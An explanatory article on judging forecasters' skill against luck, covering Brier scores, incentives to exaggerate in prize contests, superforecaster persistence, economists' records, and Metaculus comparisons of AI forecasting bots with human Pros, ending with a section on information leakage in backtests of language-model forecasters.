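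The earlier forecaster who is 10 points off on toss-ups incurs an average penalty of 0.1², or 0.01, per question. Luck has a standard deviation of 0.1 on a single question, ten times the effect of skill. Averaging over *N* questions leaves the penalty unchanged but divides the standard deviation of luck by √N. The two are equal at 100 questions, which gives the 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster. At 400 questions the penalty is twice the standard deviation, which gives the 2% chance.

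If a forecaster's error on toss-ups is e, luck and skill have equal effects after 1/e² questions, so halving the error quadruples the number needed. A forecaster who is 20 points off (e = 0.2) has a 16% chance of beating a perfect rival after 25 questions and a 2% chance after 100. For one who is only 5 points off, the chances fall to those levels after 400 and 1,600 questions, and few tournaments are long enough to distinguish a very good forecaster from a nearly perfect one.

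The number of questions needed rises further when there are many rivals. A perfect forecaster needs about 270 toss-up questions to have a 95% chance of beating one rival whose forecasts are off by 10 percentage points. The forecaster needs about 1,100 to have the same chance of beating every one of 99 such rivals, if the rivals' errors are independent.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so MacKay also compares two forecasters directly. If their forecasts typically differ by δ, the difference between their average scores over N questions has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N. For 100 questions and a typical difference of 10 percentage points, that maximum is 0.01, so the 0.02 lead in his rule of thumb is at least two standard deviations. In his department's World Cup tournament, he judged that the top 15 to 20 entrants could be ranked confidently only to within three to five places either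 way.

The client can use this limit to set a benchmark for the consultancy's lead forecaster, who beat the crowd by 0.015 on the 40 questions that reached their closing dates. Suppose all twelve of the firm's forecasters were as accurate as the crowd but typically differed from it by 10 points. Luck would then give each one's lead a standard deviation of up to 0.1/√40, or 0.016. The highest of twelve leads is expected to be 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the luckiest forecaster should beat the crowd by up to 0.026. The lead forecaster's margin is smaller than that, so her record on these questions gives no reason to think she is better than the crowd.

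### Why a prize for first place rewards exaggeration

These calculations assume that contestants report what they believe, but a contest with a single prize gives them a reason not to. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters, one who thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who thinks it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she says 95% instead, she wins whenever it happens, so by her own estimate her chance of winning rises to 80%. Exaggerating raises the squared error she expects by 0.0225, which would reduce her expected payment if the organisers paid her according to her score, but the prize depends only on ranking.

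Adding competitors can leave an honest expert with no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes a single event that has a 50% chance of happening. Alice correctly says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens, and Charlie wins if it doesn't.

Contestants do act on this. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a data science competition site, to predict US college basketball results. Witkowski and colleagues recount that he modelled both the games and what his rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, which won prizes. His win was evidence of considerable skill, but some of it was skill at contests, which wouldn't help an employer who wanted accurate probabilities.

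The incentive reverses for someone who is ahead. MacKay led his department's World Cup tournament with a few games to go, and protected his lead by submitting much more cautious forecasts than the ones he had calculated. He then noticed that these cautious forecasts nearly matched the bookmakers' odds, which the runner-up had been copying all along.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a perfect forecaster can gain from this sort of caution. Suppose she knows that each of ten events has a 90% chance of happening, while her only rival forecasts 50% for all of them. If she says 90%, she beats the rival when eight or more events happen and ties when seven do. If she says 70%, she also wins when seven happen and ties when six do. Her chance of taking the prize, with ties settled by a coin toss,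 rises from about 96% to 99%, although each forecast is now 20 percentage points too low. Monroe and colleagues prove that a forecaster who is far ahead can have a reason to hedge like this however many questions there are, contrary to the common belief that a long contest makes people honest.

More encouragingly, they also find that two forecasters will report roughly what they believe if they think they are closely matched and are unsure enough about each other's forecasts. With a larger group of strong contestants, the authors expect exaggeration to return, because each must beat the best of all the others.

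### Other ways to choose a winner

The easiest reforms limit what contestants can learn during the contest. MacKay recommends collecting every forecast before the first event, and Monroe and colleagues suggest revealing less on the leaderboard, so that people don't know whether to gamble or protect a lead. Neither change removes the incentive to exaggerate forecasts from the start. Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can't always make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy if it picks its winner by a fixed rule with no randomness.

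Their alternative is a series of lotteries, one for each question. With *n* contestants, each contestant's chance of winning a lottery is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the squared error. The contestant who wins the most lotteries gets the prize. A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so she maximises her chance in each lottery by maximising her own expected score, which means reporting what she believes. This works if the events are independent and contestants know it. With enough questions, the most accurate forecaster almost certainly wins.

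The drawback is that the lotteries can require a very large number of questions. Even a perfect forecaster's chance in any one lottery is at most 2/n, so the lotteries add a lot of luck. Frongillo and colleagues calculate how many questions would guarantee a good choice. Suppose an organiser wants to be 95% sure of picking someone whose average squared error in estimating probabilities is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's. With 100 honest contestants, their formulas give about 1,520 questions for simply choosing the highest score and about 444,000 for the lotteries. Both figures allow for the worst case, and fewer questions would often be enough. The proof for the highest-score rule divides the 5% risk of a bad choice among the contestants, much as the Bonferroni correction does, so the number of questions that rule requires grows slowly, and ten times as many contestants would add only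 about 460.

Frongillo and colleagues propose a compromise. The organiser still picks the winner partly at random, but a small change in one forecast has little effect on anyone's chance of winning. Contestants then have no good reason to submit forecasts far from their beliefs, and the number of questions needed again grows only with the logarithm of the number of contestants. In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no important competition that has used either this method or the lotteries. They think this is partly because organisers dislike choosing winners at random.

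Their own method involves no randomness. It compares each forecast with the average forecast of the most accurate other contestants, instead of with the outcome. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% scores very badly under the usual rule, but well under this one if her most accurate peers said about 4%. To keep the comparison fair, the method identifies those peers without using her forecasts or the outcome of the question being scored.

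Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on data from two tournaments, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions and the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. They repeatedly scored everyone on a random set of 5 to 40 questions, then checked how well those scores predicted ordinary squared-error scores on ten hold-out questions. In both tournaments, the new scores predicted better than the usual ones. But the hold-out questions came from the same tournaments, so this doesn't show that the method would predict performance in a later year. Old data also can't show whether contestants would be more honest under the new rule, and the researchers haven't proved that for the method itself. A forecaster who is right when all the leading contestants are wrong would lose points under the method, so it could overlook someone whose main strength is knowing things that other good forecasters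 don't.

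## Check whether top forecasters stay ahead on new questions

A benchmark for luck shows how surprising a past record is, but scoring the same person again on new questions is a more direct test of skill. In a persistence test, a researcher ranks a pool of forecasters on one set of questions, then scores all of them on a second set not used in the ranking. Leaders who were only lucky will fall back to about average, while skilled ones will stay ahead, though usually by less than before.

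Researchers usually report the result as a correlation between the two sets of scores. It is 1 if the first scores predict the second perfectly and 0 if they don't help predict them, as in the hypothetical pool of 100 forecasters with no skill. With a correlation of 0.4, someone who scored two standard deviations above average on the first set should be expected to score about 0.8 standard deviations above average on the second.

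The two sets of questions can come from the same period or different periods. Splitting one year's questions at random tests whether people who forecast some questions well also forecast others well. Using next year's questions also tests whether they keep up the effort, which matters more to a client about to hire one of them.

### The Good Judgment Project's top 2%

The best-known persistence test comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how five teams and a control group put probabilities on hundreds of geopolitical questions, generally about events between a month and a year away. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The Good Judgment Project won by combining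 the forecasts of thousands of volunteers.

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, explain how the project chose its superforecasters. Each season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. At the end of each season, the project ranked the volunteers in each experimental group by Brier score or, in its prediction markets, by earnings. It then invited the top 2% of each group to work as superforecasters in the next season. In the groups ranked by Brier score, a volunteer who skipped a question received the group's median score for it, so people gained little by avoiding hard questions.

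The project therefore chose its superforecasters before it had the results used to test them. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate over hundreds of questions and, for two years in a row, did not show the expected regression to the mean. Kokotajlo gives a correlation of 0.65 between one year's performance and the next across all the forecasters, and says that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status each year. He also quotes a finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

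If luck alone had decided the rankings, only about 2% of superforecasters would have finished in the top 2% again. The project's results therefore rule out the possibility, raised by Aldous's simulation, that its best forecasters were merely lucky. They are also better evidence than any one top forecaster's score. Doug Lorch had the best score in the second year, 0.14 on a scale where random guessing would have scored 0.53, but anyone who singles him out for that year is again selecting a forecaster after seeing the results.

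The 2% cut-off for superforecasters is arbitrary. In the forum discussion *Are "superforecasters" a real phenomenon?*, a superforecaster who had taken part from the beginning wrote that the same people did well year after year, and that even their ranking within the group was far more stable than chance would produce. But he doubted there was a sharp break between the top 2% and everyone else. Another participant compared the title to playing in the NBA, whose players are much better at basketball than most people but aren't a separate kind of person.

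### Did the project find good forecasters or make them?

When the project selected the superforecasters, it also changed their working conditions by putting them in teams with other top performers, where they could share information and discuss their forecasts. *Superforecasters*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that members of these teams were more likely than other forecasters to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions. Their later scores could therefore reflect this help as well as the skill that got them selected. In Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, Barbara Mellers, who ran the project with Philip Tetlock, describes choosing the superforecasters and forming the teams as a single intervention, "our best, strongest intervention".

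The 70% figure suggests that the teams mattered. If scores follow a bell curve in both years, a correlation of 0.65 implies that only about 27% of the top 2% will be in the top 2% again. For 70% to return, the correlation would have to be about 0.95, or something would have to raise each superforecaster's score by about 0.9 standard deviations, which being in an elite team could have done. This calculation is rough because the 0.65 covers the whole pool and the rule for keeping the title may have been looser than finishing in the top 2% of everyone. Still, an average superforecaster who started about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean should have fallen to about 1.6, so if they didn't fall, something probably improved them.

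The cleanest way to separate the two explanations would have been to put a random half of the top 2% in elite teams and leave the rest where they were. The project instead invited top performers in general. Mellers and her colleagues support four explanations for the superforecasters' success: thinking abilities and styles, skills specific to forecasting, motivation, and a better environment. They conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

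The project gave a one-hour training module to randomly chosen volunteers, and Kokotajlo reports that it improved accuracy in all four years, so some of the skill can be taught. Teams were also 23% more accurate than individuals on average, but teamwork alone cannot explain the superforecasters' lead, because other volunteers worked in teams too. According to figures Kokotajlo quotes from Tetlock, prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and superforecaster teams beat the markets by 15% to 30%. If these percentages are reductions in the Brier score, as Kokotajlo infers, superforecaster teams' scores were 32% to 44% lower than those of ordinary teams. Better teammates could still explain some of that gap.

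In *Crowd prediction systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) compared elite and ordinary forecasters in teams that stated probabilities and in prediction markets, where people traded individually. The elite crowd was more accurate in both settings, although the ordinary crowd was three times as large. The elite advantage therefore doesn't depend on team discussion. However, the ordinary crowd included newcomers as well as forecasters who had ranked below the top 2%, so the elite forecasters also had more practice.

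The strongest evidence for discovery comes from Atanasov and Himmelstein's study of 515 of the project's volunteers who worked alone. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves and found a correlation of 0.74 between the scores on each half, which shows that some people were clearly better than others without any help from teammates.

Top forecasters may have been better because they tried harder. The superforecaster in the forum discussion thought the biggest difference between them and the rest was how often they updated. Many of the poorer performers stopped forecasting, and their old forecasts became outdated. He and his colleagues sometimes changed a forecast a couple of days before a question closed, when the event had already happened or could no longer happen. This noticeably improved their scores. He compared the contest to a computer game in which players need some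 ability but win by spending more than everyone else.

Effort is a real advantage if the forecaster will make the same effort for a client. But a client who needs one forecast three months in advance gains nothing from a forecaster's hard work in the final week. That client should compare forecasts that the candidates made on the same day, well before the questions closed.

### How many questions does it take?

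Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, repeated the persistence test in a later IARPA tournament, which assigned forecasters to research groups at random. In the first season, 326 volunteers chose which of 188 questions to forecast. In the second, 547 paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, forecast questions from a list of 398. The researchers ordered each season's questions by resolution date and compared scores on the first half with scores on the second. Both halves came from the same season, so nobody was promoted to an elite team in between.

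| Forecasters | Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, whole pool | One year and the next | 0.65 |
| Good Judgment Project, ranked by Brier score | Seasons 2 and 3; seasons 3 and 4 | 0.37; 0.44 |
| Good Judgment Project, ranked by market earnings | Seasons 2 and 3; seasons 3 and 4 | 0.25; 0.18 |
| Good Judgment Project, working alone | Random halves of each person's questions | 0.74 |
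| Later tournament, volunteers | First and second half of a season | 0.36 |
| Later tournament, paid workers | First and second half of a season | 0.54 |

The number of questions explains part of the difference between these results. Averaging over *n* questions divides the variance of luck by *n* but leaves the variance of skill unchanged. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences in skill, is therefore

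n / (n + k)

where *k* is the number of questions at which skill and luck contribute equally. The correlation between two equal sets of questions estimates the reliability of either set.

The volunteers in the later tournament answered an average of 14 questions, or seven in each half. A correlation of 0.36 on seven questions gives a *k* of about 12. The paid workers averaged 55 questions, and their *k* is about 23. The 515 people working alone had about 21 questions in each half, and their *k* is about 8. These figures are rough because some volunteers answered far more questions than others, but they suggest that in a mixed pool of amateurs, differences in skill become as important as luck after about 8 to 23 questions.

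That is far fewer than the 100 questions in MacKay's toss-up example, which compared a perfect forecaster with a fairly good one. A tournament pool also contains people who guess wildly or stop paying attention. A few questions are enough to tell them from a careful forecaster, but choosing between the two best people in the pool takes many more.

Skill also seems less stable from year to year than within a year. On these figures, a forecaster's scores on 40 questions in a season should have a reliability of at least 0.63, but rankings by Brier score had correlations of only 0.37 and 0.44 from one season to the next. These correlations may be low partly because the project gave everyone who skipped a question the same median score and generally moved the top 2% to elite teams, which removed them from the comparison. People's circumstances also change, and Kokotajlo suggests that volunteers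 stopped following the news when they had children, fell ill or changed jobs. A record from last year should therefore count for more than an equally long one from five years ago.

Himmelstein and his colleagues also tracked how well past results predicted later accuracy as a season went on. They scored everyone on the first 10 questions to resolve, then the first 20, and so on, and each time used those scores to predict accuracy on questions that resolved much later. Before any questions had resolved, they had to rely on tests of reasoning and knowledge, questionnaires and background details. Once 20 had resolved, past performance predicted later accuracy better than those measures did in both seasons. A researcher writing in Scientific American similarly reports that a record of about 20 questions was enough to start giving better forecasters more weight.

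The 20-question figure counts all the questions that had resolved in the tournament, and the average volunteer had answered only some of them. "Past performance" also included how active people were. Until more than 40 questions had resolved, a volunteer's number of forecasts predicted their later accuracy better than their past accuracy did. Among the paid workers, who all had to make a minimum number of forecasts each week, past accuracy was the best predictor as soon as it became available.

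The final test covered the last 64 questions for the volunteers and the last 98 for the paid workers, none of which had been used to build the predictions.

| Basis for predicting accuracy | Correlation, volunteers | Correlation, paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and questionnaires only | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Past accuracy, adjusted for each question's difficulty | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| The same, also adjusted for when each forecast was made | 0.36 | 0.55 |
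| Item response model | 0.41 | 0.55 |

Adjusting for timing helps because forecasting gets easier as a question's closing date approaches. Someone who joins every question in its last week will look better than an equally skilled person who joins at the start. An item response model, which examiners use to score tests, goes further by giving more weight to questions that separate strong forecasters from weak ones. It did no better than the simpler timing adjustment among the paid workers, and its lead among the volunteers was not statistically significant. A client without a statistician can get much of the benefit by comparing candidates only on the same questions and the same dates.

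### What helps before the results are in?

Some questions take years to resolve, so a client may have to choose forecasters before any scores exist. Atanasov and Himmelstein tested other measures on the 515 people who worked alone. This table shows how well some of those measures predicted accuracy. If a measure was calculated from people's forecasts, it was compared with their accuracy on a separate set of questions. The signs are set so that a positive number always means better accuracy.

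| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Past accuracy, for comparison | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecast | 0.60 |
| Closeness to the crowd, first forecast on each question only | 0.52 |
| Making small revisions instead of large ones | 0.45 |
| Revising often | 0.32 |
| Tests of reasoning | 0.27 |
| Test of political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Questionnaire on open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
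| Advanced degree | About 0 |
| Forecaster's own rating of their expertise | 0 |

Closeness to the crowd works because the average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than most individual forecasts. The researchers measured it as the squared distance between a person's forecast and the crowd's, which can be calculated on the first day. Like the peer comparison in WOMAC, this measure penalises anyone who knows better than the crowd. A candidate who knew about the test could also pass it by copying the crowd.

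Credentials were a much worse guide. In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, which Atanasov and Himmelstein summarise, experts whom governments, companies and the media consulted more often tended to be more overconfident (a correlation of 0.33). A client may do worse choosing forecasters by fame than by a short reasoning test.

These measures can identify good forecasters without explaining what makes them good. People who revise their forecasts often may be more accurate because they follow the news. If so, paying people to revise more often would mostly produce more revisions rather than better forecasts. The superforecaster in the forum discussion made a similar point, but he agreed that sensible incentives would probably have some effect.

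### Do successful traders stay ahead?

Rankings by market earnings were less persistent than rankings by Brier score, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.18. Atanasov, Witkowski and their colleagues had expected this, because one large bet can account for much of a trader's profit. Suppose a trader with $1,000 spends half of it on contracts that cost 25 cents and pay $1 if an event happens. If it does, the trader finishes with $2,500. A more careful trader might make a hundred small bets, be right more often than the market, and finish with $1,300. The second trader's profit is much better evidence of skill, even though the first trader ranks higher.

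A Brier score limits how much one question can affect a forecaster's overall score. On the scale the project used, the worst possible score on a question is 2, however confident the forecaster was.

The researchers were more surprised by the very best traders. When the project later asked these traders to state probabilities, they were about as accurate as the people it had chosen by Brier score. Earnings therefore ranked the whole pool poorly but still identified a strong group at the top. This was a research tournament with many questions, so someone looking at a betting site's leaderboard should find out how many separate bets produced each profit, and whether the trader would still rank highly without the largest one.

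### Why do economists' records look different?

Studies of economists have found much less evidence that top forecasters stay ahead. *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?* (D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan, 2012) applied a bootstrap like the one described earlier to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects economists' predictions every quarter. It found little evidence that the best forecasters did better than luck could explain, though a small group did worse than bad luck could explain.

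In *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?*, Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2019) examined Bloomberg's surveys of forecasts for US economic data. After correcting for the many comparisons, they found very little evidence that any individual could beat the simple average of the others' forecasts. But in *Are Some Forecasters' Probability Assessments of Macro Variables Better Than Those of Others?*, Clements (2020) applied a bootstrap to economists' probability forecasts and found real differences between the economists.

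Economists' shorter records may help explain the clash with the Good Judgment Project, but they seem unlikely to be the whole explanation. An economist who answers a quarterly survey for five years takes part in only 20 rounds. With the values of *k* from the tournaments, 20 rounds would give a reliability of between 0.47 and 0.71, which should be enough to reveal some skill. The real number of independent cases is smaller, though, because one recession can spoil several forecasts in a row.

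Economists probably also differ less in skill than volunteers do. Their employers have already rejected many weak candidates, and the survey asks them about their own field. If the standard deviation of skill among economists were half that among the volunteers, *k* would be four times as large, and the reliability of 20 rounds would fall to between 0.18 and 0.38. Differences in skill might then exist but be hard to detect. This explanation also fits the finding that the clearest differences are at the bottom of the survey, where a few poor forecasters have got past this screening.

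The best economists are even harder to identify because economists read the same official statistics and often use similar models. Suppose they all predict growth of between 1.8% and 2.2%, and the economy then shrinks by 1%. They have all made a large error, and the most accurate forecaster is whoever happened to give the lowest number. Volunteers in a geopolitical tournament differ more, since some check the news daily while others haven't looked at a question for a month.

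Clements's result suggests a further reason, that a single number reveals less about a forecaster than a set of probabilities. Imagine two economists who both predict growth of 2%. One says there is a 90% chance that growth will be between 1.5% and 2.5%, and the other says 50%. If the true chance is 50%, the first economist's expected penalty for overconfidence about that range is (0.9 − 0.5)², or 0.16. Yet their errors are identical if we score only the prediction of 2%. Clements used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, as D'Agostino and his colleagues did, so the type of people involved is unlikely to explain why the results differ. He explored whether newcomers to the survey might be worse at the harder task of giving probabilities, in which case experience would explain some of the difference.

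The Bloomberg study conflicts with the superforecaster evidence less than it seems to, because it compared economists with the average forecast, which is harder to beat than most individual forecasters. Many individual errors cancel out in an average, so an economist can be reliably better than most colleagues and still lose to it. According to Kokotajlo, the Good Judgment Project's combined forecasts also did at least as well as its best superforecasters.

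No study varies all of these factors at once, so their relative importance is uncertain. The type of forecast and the narrow spread of skill seem the most convincing explanations. A client choosing among professional economists who give single-number forecasts would do well to drop anyone with a persistently bad record and average the rest. Looking for a top forecaster makes more sense in a large, mixed pool of people who give probabilities on many questions.

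### Choose a small group instead of one winner

A client who finds evidence that top forecasters stay ahead still doesn't have to rely on just one of them. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014), in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, proposed ranking people by a sign of ability, such as the accuracy of their recent judgements, and averaging the answers of the top few, for example the top five. They tested this in simulations and on 90 existing data sets, and it did well in a wide range of conditions. Relying on the best individual or on the whole crowd did well in some conditions but badly in others.

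Suppose ordinary forecasters typically miss the true probability by 20 percentage points and top forecasters miss it by 10. Averaging forecasts reduces the errors people make independently, but not the errors they share.

| Forecast | Typical miss if errors are independent | Typical miss if half of each squared error is shared |
|---|---|---|
| One top forecaster | 10 points | 10 points |
| Average of five top forecasters | 4.5 points | 7.7 points |
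| Average of 100 ordinary forecasters | 2 points | 14.2 points |

The crowd of 100 forecasters is much more accurate than the five good ones if everyone errs independently. If people tend to be wrong together, most of the benefit of the larger crowd disappears, and the five do better. The group of five beats the single top forecaster in both cases. It also protects the client if one of the five was chosen because of a lucky record, since the other four dilute that person's errors. A client who hired only that person would have no other forecasts to rely on.

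Another option is to keep everyone and give better forecasters more weight. Himmelstein and his colleagues tested this on the final questions of each season. For the volunteers, weighting by past accuracy, adjusted for difficulty and timing, lowered the combined forecast's Brier score from 0.271 to 0.240, an improvement of 11%. Weighting by the tests and questionnaires alone did just as well, at 0.239. For the paid workers, past accuracy lowered the score from 0.339 to 0.324, or about 4%, and the tests only to 0.331. More sophisticated accuracy measures added little in either season, so a client can start with a simple ranking.

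The benefit depends on how the group was chosen. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* describes a CSET-Foretell team that was labelled "top forecasters" but finished well behind another team. A client offered a panel of top forecasters should ask for its combined score on questions that opened after the panel was chosen, and compare that with the score of a plain average of everyone's forecasts on the same questions.

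## Compare the best AI forecasters with the best humans

A client can test a panel of top forecasters on questions that opened after the panel was chosen, and Metaculus does something similar with AI. Developers enter bots, programs that use large language models to research questions and give probabilities. Metaculus compares the best bots with ten of its Pro Forecasters, whom it chose for their past accuracy and for explaining their reasoning clearly. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed but the Pros answered only 99 of the questions, so picking the bot that did best on those 99 would have exaggerated how well AI forecasts.

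### How the scores work

Suppose the bots gave a probability *b* to what actually happened, and the Pros gave it a probability *p*. The bots' head-to-head score is

100 × ln(b / p)

A score of zero means the two sides did equally well, and a positive score means the bots did better. If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the Pros give it 75% and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or −22. If it doesn't happen, the bots score +47, because they gave the actual outcome a 40% chance and the Pros gave it only 25%.

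A peer score is a forecaster's average head-to-head score against everyone else who answered the question. Everyone's peer scores on a question add up to zero. Hard questions don't lower a forecaster's peer score, because they are hard for everyone else too. But unlike a Brier score, a peer score has no lower limit, so one confident mistake can ruin a record.

This happened to the bot described earlier that ranked 40th among the bots but first against the Pros in 2024. Its 1% forecast for the "Rockstar" award, which the typical bot put at 62%, got a peer score of −383. Its first place was no more reliable than its 40th, and anyone who had announced in September 2024 that this AI was beating the professionals would have been describing a lucky result. The comparison with the Pros rested on at most 47 questions' worth of evidence, and the 95% confidence interval for the bot's average score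 ran from −14 to 28. Metaculus's later figures put the bot, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 13th of 55 that season and 42nd of 44 in the next.

### Choose the bots on one set of questions and test them on another

Metaculus avoids this with what it calls a qualification tournament. In spring 2026 it picked the Pros' questions at random from each week's upcoming bot questions, within some scheduling limits. It ranked the bots by their total peer score on the questions the Pros did not answer, and put the top ten in a team. On each yes-or-no question that both sides answered, the team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus then compared the bot team with a Pro team formed in the same way.

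Some bots probably qualified through luck, but that luck doesn't help them on the shared questions. Ranking by total score also kept out two bots that had averages good enough for the top five but had answered only 51 and 137 questions.

The rule was more complicated in 2024, when Metaculus also used the qualifying questions to decide how many bots to put in the team, up to ten. Wilson and Bash, who analysed the early 2025 results for Metaculus, report that they chose the simpler rule before they knew those results.

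The conditions were not equal. In spring 2026 the Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts, while the bots had 90 minutes and worked separately. Neither side could see the other's forecasts.

### What the results show

| Season | Bots entered | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 55 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
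| October–December 2024 | 44 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | 45 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | 96 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | 173 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

A score of −20.0 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. At −1.25, they gave it about 1% less. For comparison, the forecaster from earlier sections who is 10 percentage points off on toss-ups would average about −2.0 against a perfect rival.

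The first four results show that the Pros were better, but they don't show a trend. Metaculus pointed out that the bots' true score could have been −15 in every season. Someone who drew a line through the four scores would have predicted that the bots would keep falling behind.

The improvement in 2026 is too large to dismiss as luck. The gap narrowed by 18.8 points, with an interval of roughly 9 to 28 points after combining the margins of error from the two seasons. The mix of questions explains little of this. The 2026 test had fewer multiple-choice questions (9 instead of 17), the type on which bots had done worst in 2025, but with the 2026 mix the bots' 2025 score would still have been about −18.7.

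But the two teams' forecasts were also much closer together in 2026. The bots may have become more like the Pros, or the questions may have left less room for disagreement. These results don't show which explanation is right.

The 2026 score also doesn't show that the bots had caught up. Metaculus found that the Pros' lead was not statistically significant, but warned readers not to mistake this for a tie. The interval runs from a small lead for the bots to a deficit of almost five points. If the Pros are really 1.25 points better, and scores vary as much from question to question as they did this time, we would need about 800 shared questions, or about eight seasons at the current rate, to expect the interval to exclude zero.

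Individual scores were more favourable to the humans. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot on the shared questions, and the top qualifying bot on its own scored −4.51 against the Pro team. This is possibly because the Pros could see each other's forecasts, so each Pro's score included some help from the other nine. The bots had no such help, so they had more to gain from having their forecasts combined.

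Metaculus also tried bot teams of 28 sizes, from the top bot alone to the top 150. The four-bot team scored best against the Pros, although Metaculus said the differences among the smaller teams were too noisy to favour any one size. Using the four-bot team's score as the main result would have restored the bias that the qualifying questions remove, because Metaculus would have chosen the team's size after seeing the test results, even though the bots themselves had qualified fairly. Metaculus could still announce a four-bot team for a future season and test it on new questions.

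### Trend lines through each season's best bot

A chart of AI progress often shows only the best bot from each season, so its trend depends partly on how many bots entered. If all the bots were equally skilled and their luck was independent, the expected top score would be about 2.2 standard deviations above average with 44 entrants and 2.7 with 173. The winner would look better in the larger field even if no bot had improved.

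The effect is small in this tournament. The confidence intervals for the top ten bots in 2026 were about 8.5 points wide, which implies that luck had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The growth from 44 to 173 entrants would therefore raise the winner's average by about one point. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* puts the trend in AI forecasting at 0.9 points a month, so the growth in entrants would account for about one month of apparent progress over 15 months. In a contest with only 50 questions, luck would have more effect, and the same growth would add about 2.6 points.

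Even one point may be too much, because more than 60 of the 173 bots were Metaculus's own. Most of those used the same prompt with different language models, and eleven used the same model with different search tools. Bots this similar tend to make the same mistakes, so the field is equivalent to a smaller number of independent bots.

A larger field can also bring real gains, because more developers try more ideas and some of the ideas work. Testing the bots on separate questions distinguishes these gains from luck. If the extra entrants had only raised the top qualifying scores by luck, the bot team would have done no better on the questions it shared with the Pros.

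Another drawback of using peer scores to measure progress is that they depend on the competition. A bot's score can change just because weaker or stronger bots have joined. One solution is to keep entering the same bot and compare its ranks. Metaculus's bot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ranked 4th of 55, 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96 in successive seasons, which suggests that the other bots were improving. But Metaculus changed the bot's news source and adjusted its prompt, so it wasn't quite the same bot throughout. Metaculus's Claude 3.5 Sonnet bot recovered from 42nd of 44 to 34th of 45 and then 54th of 96.

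Trend lines are also used to predict when AI will overtake people. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that major AI models with a standard prompt could pass its community forecast (the combined forecasts of all its users) by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. On the graph that Astral Codex Ten discusses, the best of these models was still only approaching the community forecast as of May.

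Astral Codex Ten extended the line to July and added nine months of progress to allow for scaffolding, the extra software that developers build around a model. This put the best AI at about 31 points and the Pros at 36, with parity about six months away. But the nine months came from comparing a plain bot with the five best scaffolded bots, which were picked once the season's results were known. The five bots led by 5 to 11 points, and some of that lead was probably luck. However, people in the field told Astral Codex Ten that nine months was by then an underestimate.

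### Tests on questions that have already resolved

Some claims that AI matches the best human forecasters rest on backtests, which take hours instead of months. Developers try to hide everything that happened after each question's date, but the model may still have information the human forecasters lacked.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways for this information to leak in. The first is through the choice of questions. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being backtested in 2025 can infer that the answer is No, because the tester already knows the answer and a Yes could not have been known until 2026. Early resolution can also give away a Yes. One set of questions that had resolved by January 2024 included one on whether Sudan would have a civil war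 before 2036, which could have resolved that early only if the answer was Yes. At least 3.8% of that set had this flaw, as did at least 10% of another.

Search engines are a second source of leaks. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to the first nine months of that year. One result, supposedly from January, mentioned the prize. Even a correctly dated page can be a clue if the search engine ranks it highly because of later events. A search for "Wuhan" limited to the time before the pandemic prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology.

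A model's training data may also run past the cutoff date its developer gives. When the researchers asked a version of GPT-4o about a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents in November 2023, its answer was that it had no information about one, consistent with its official cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the exact date of the meeting. They couldn't prove that this was a leak, because the press had already discussed a possible meeting in October, and the model might have guessed.

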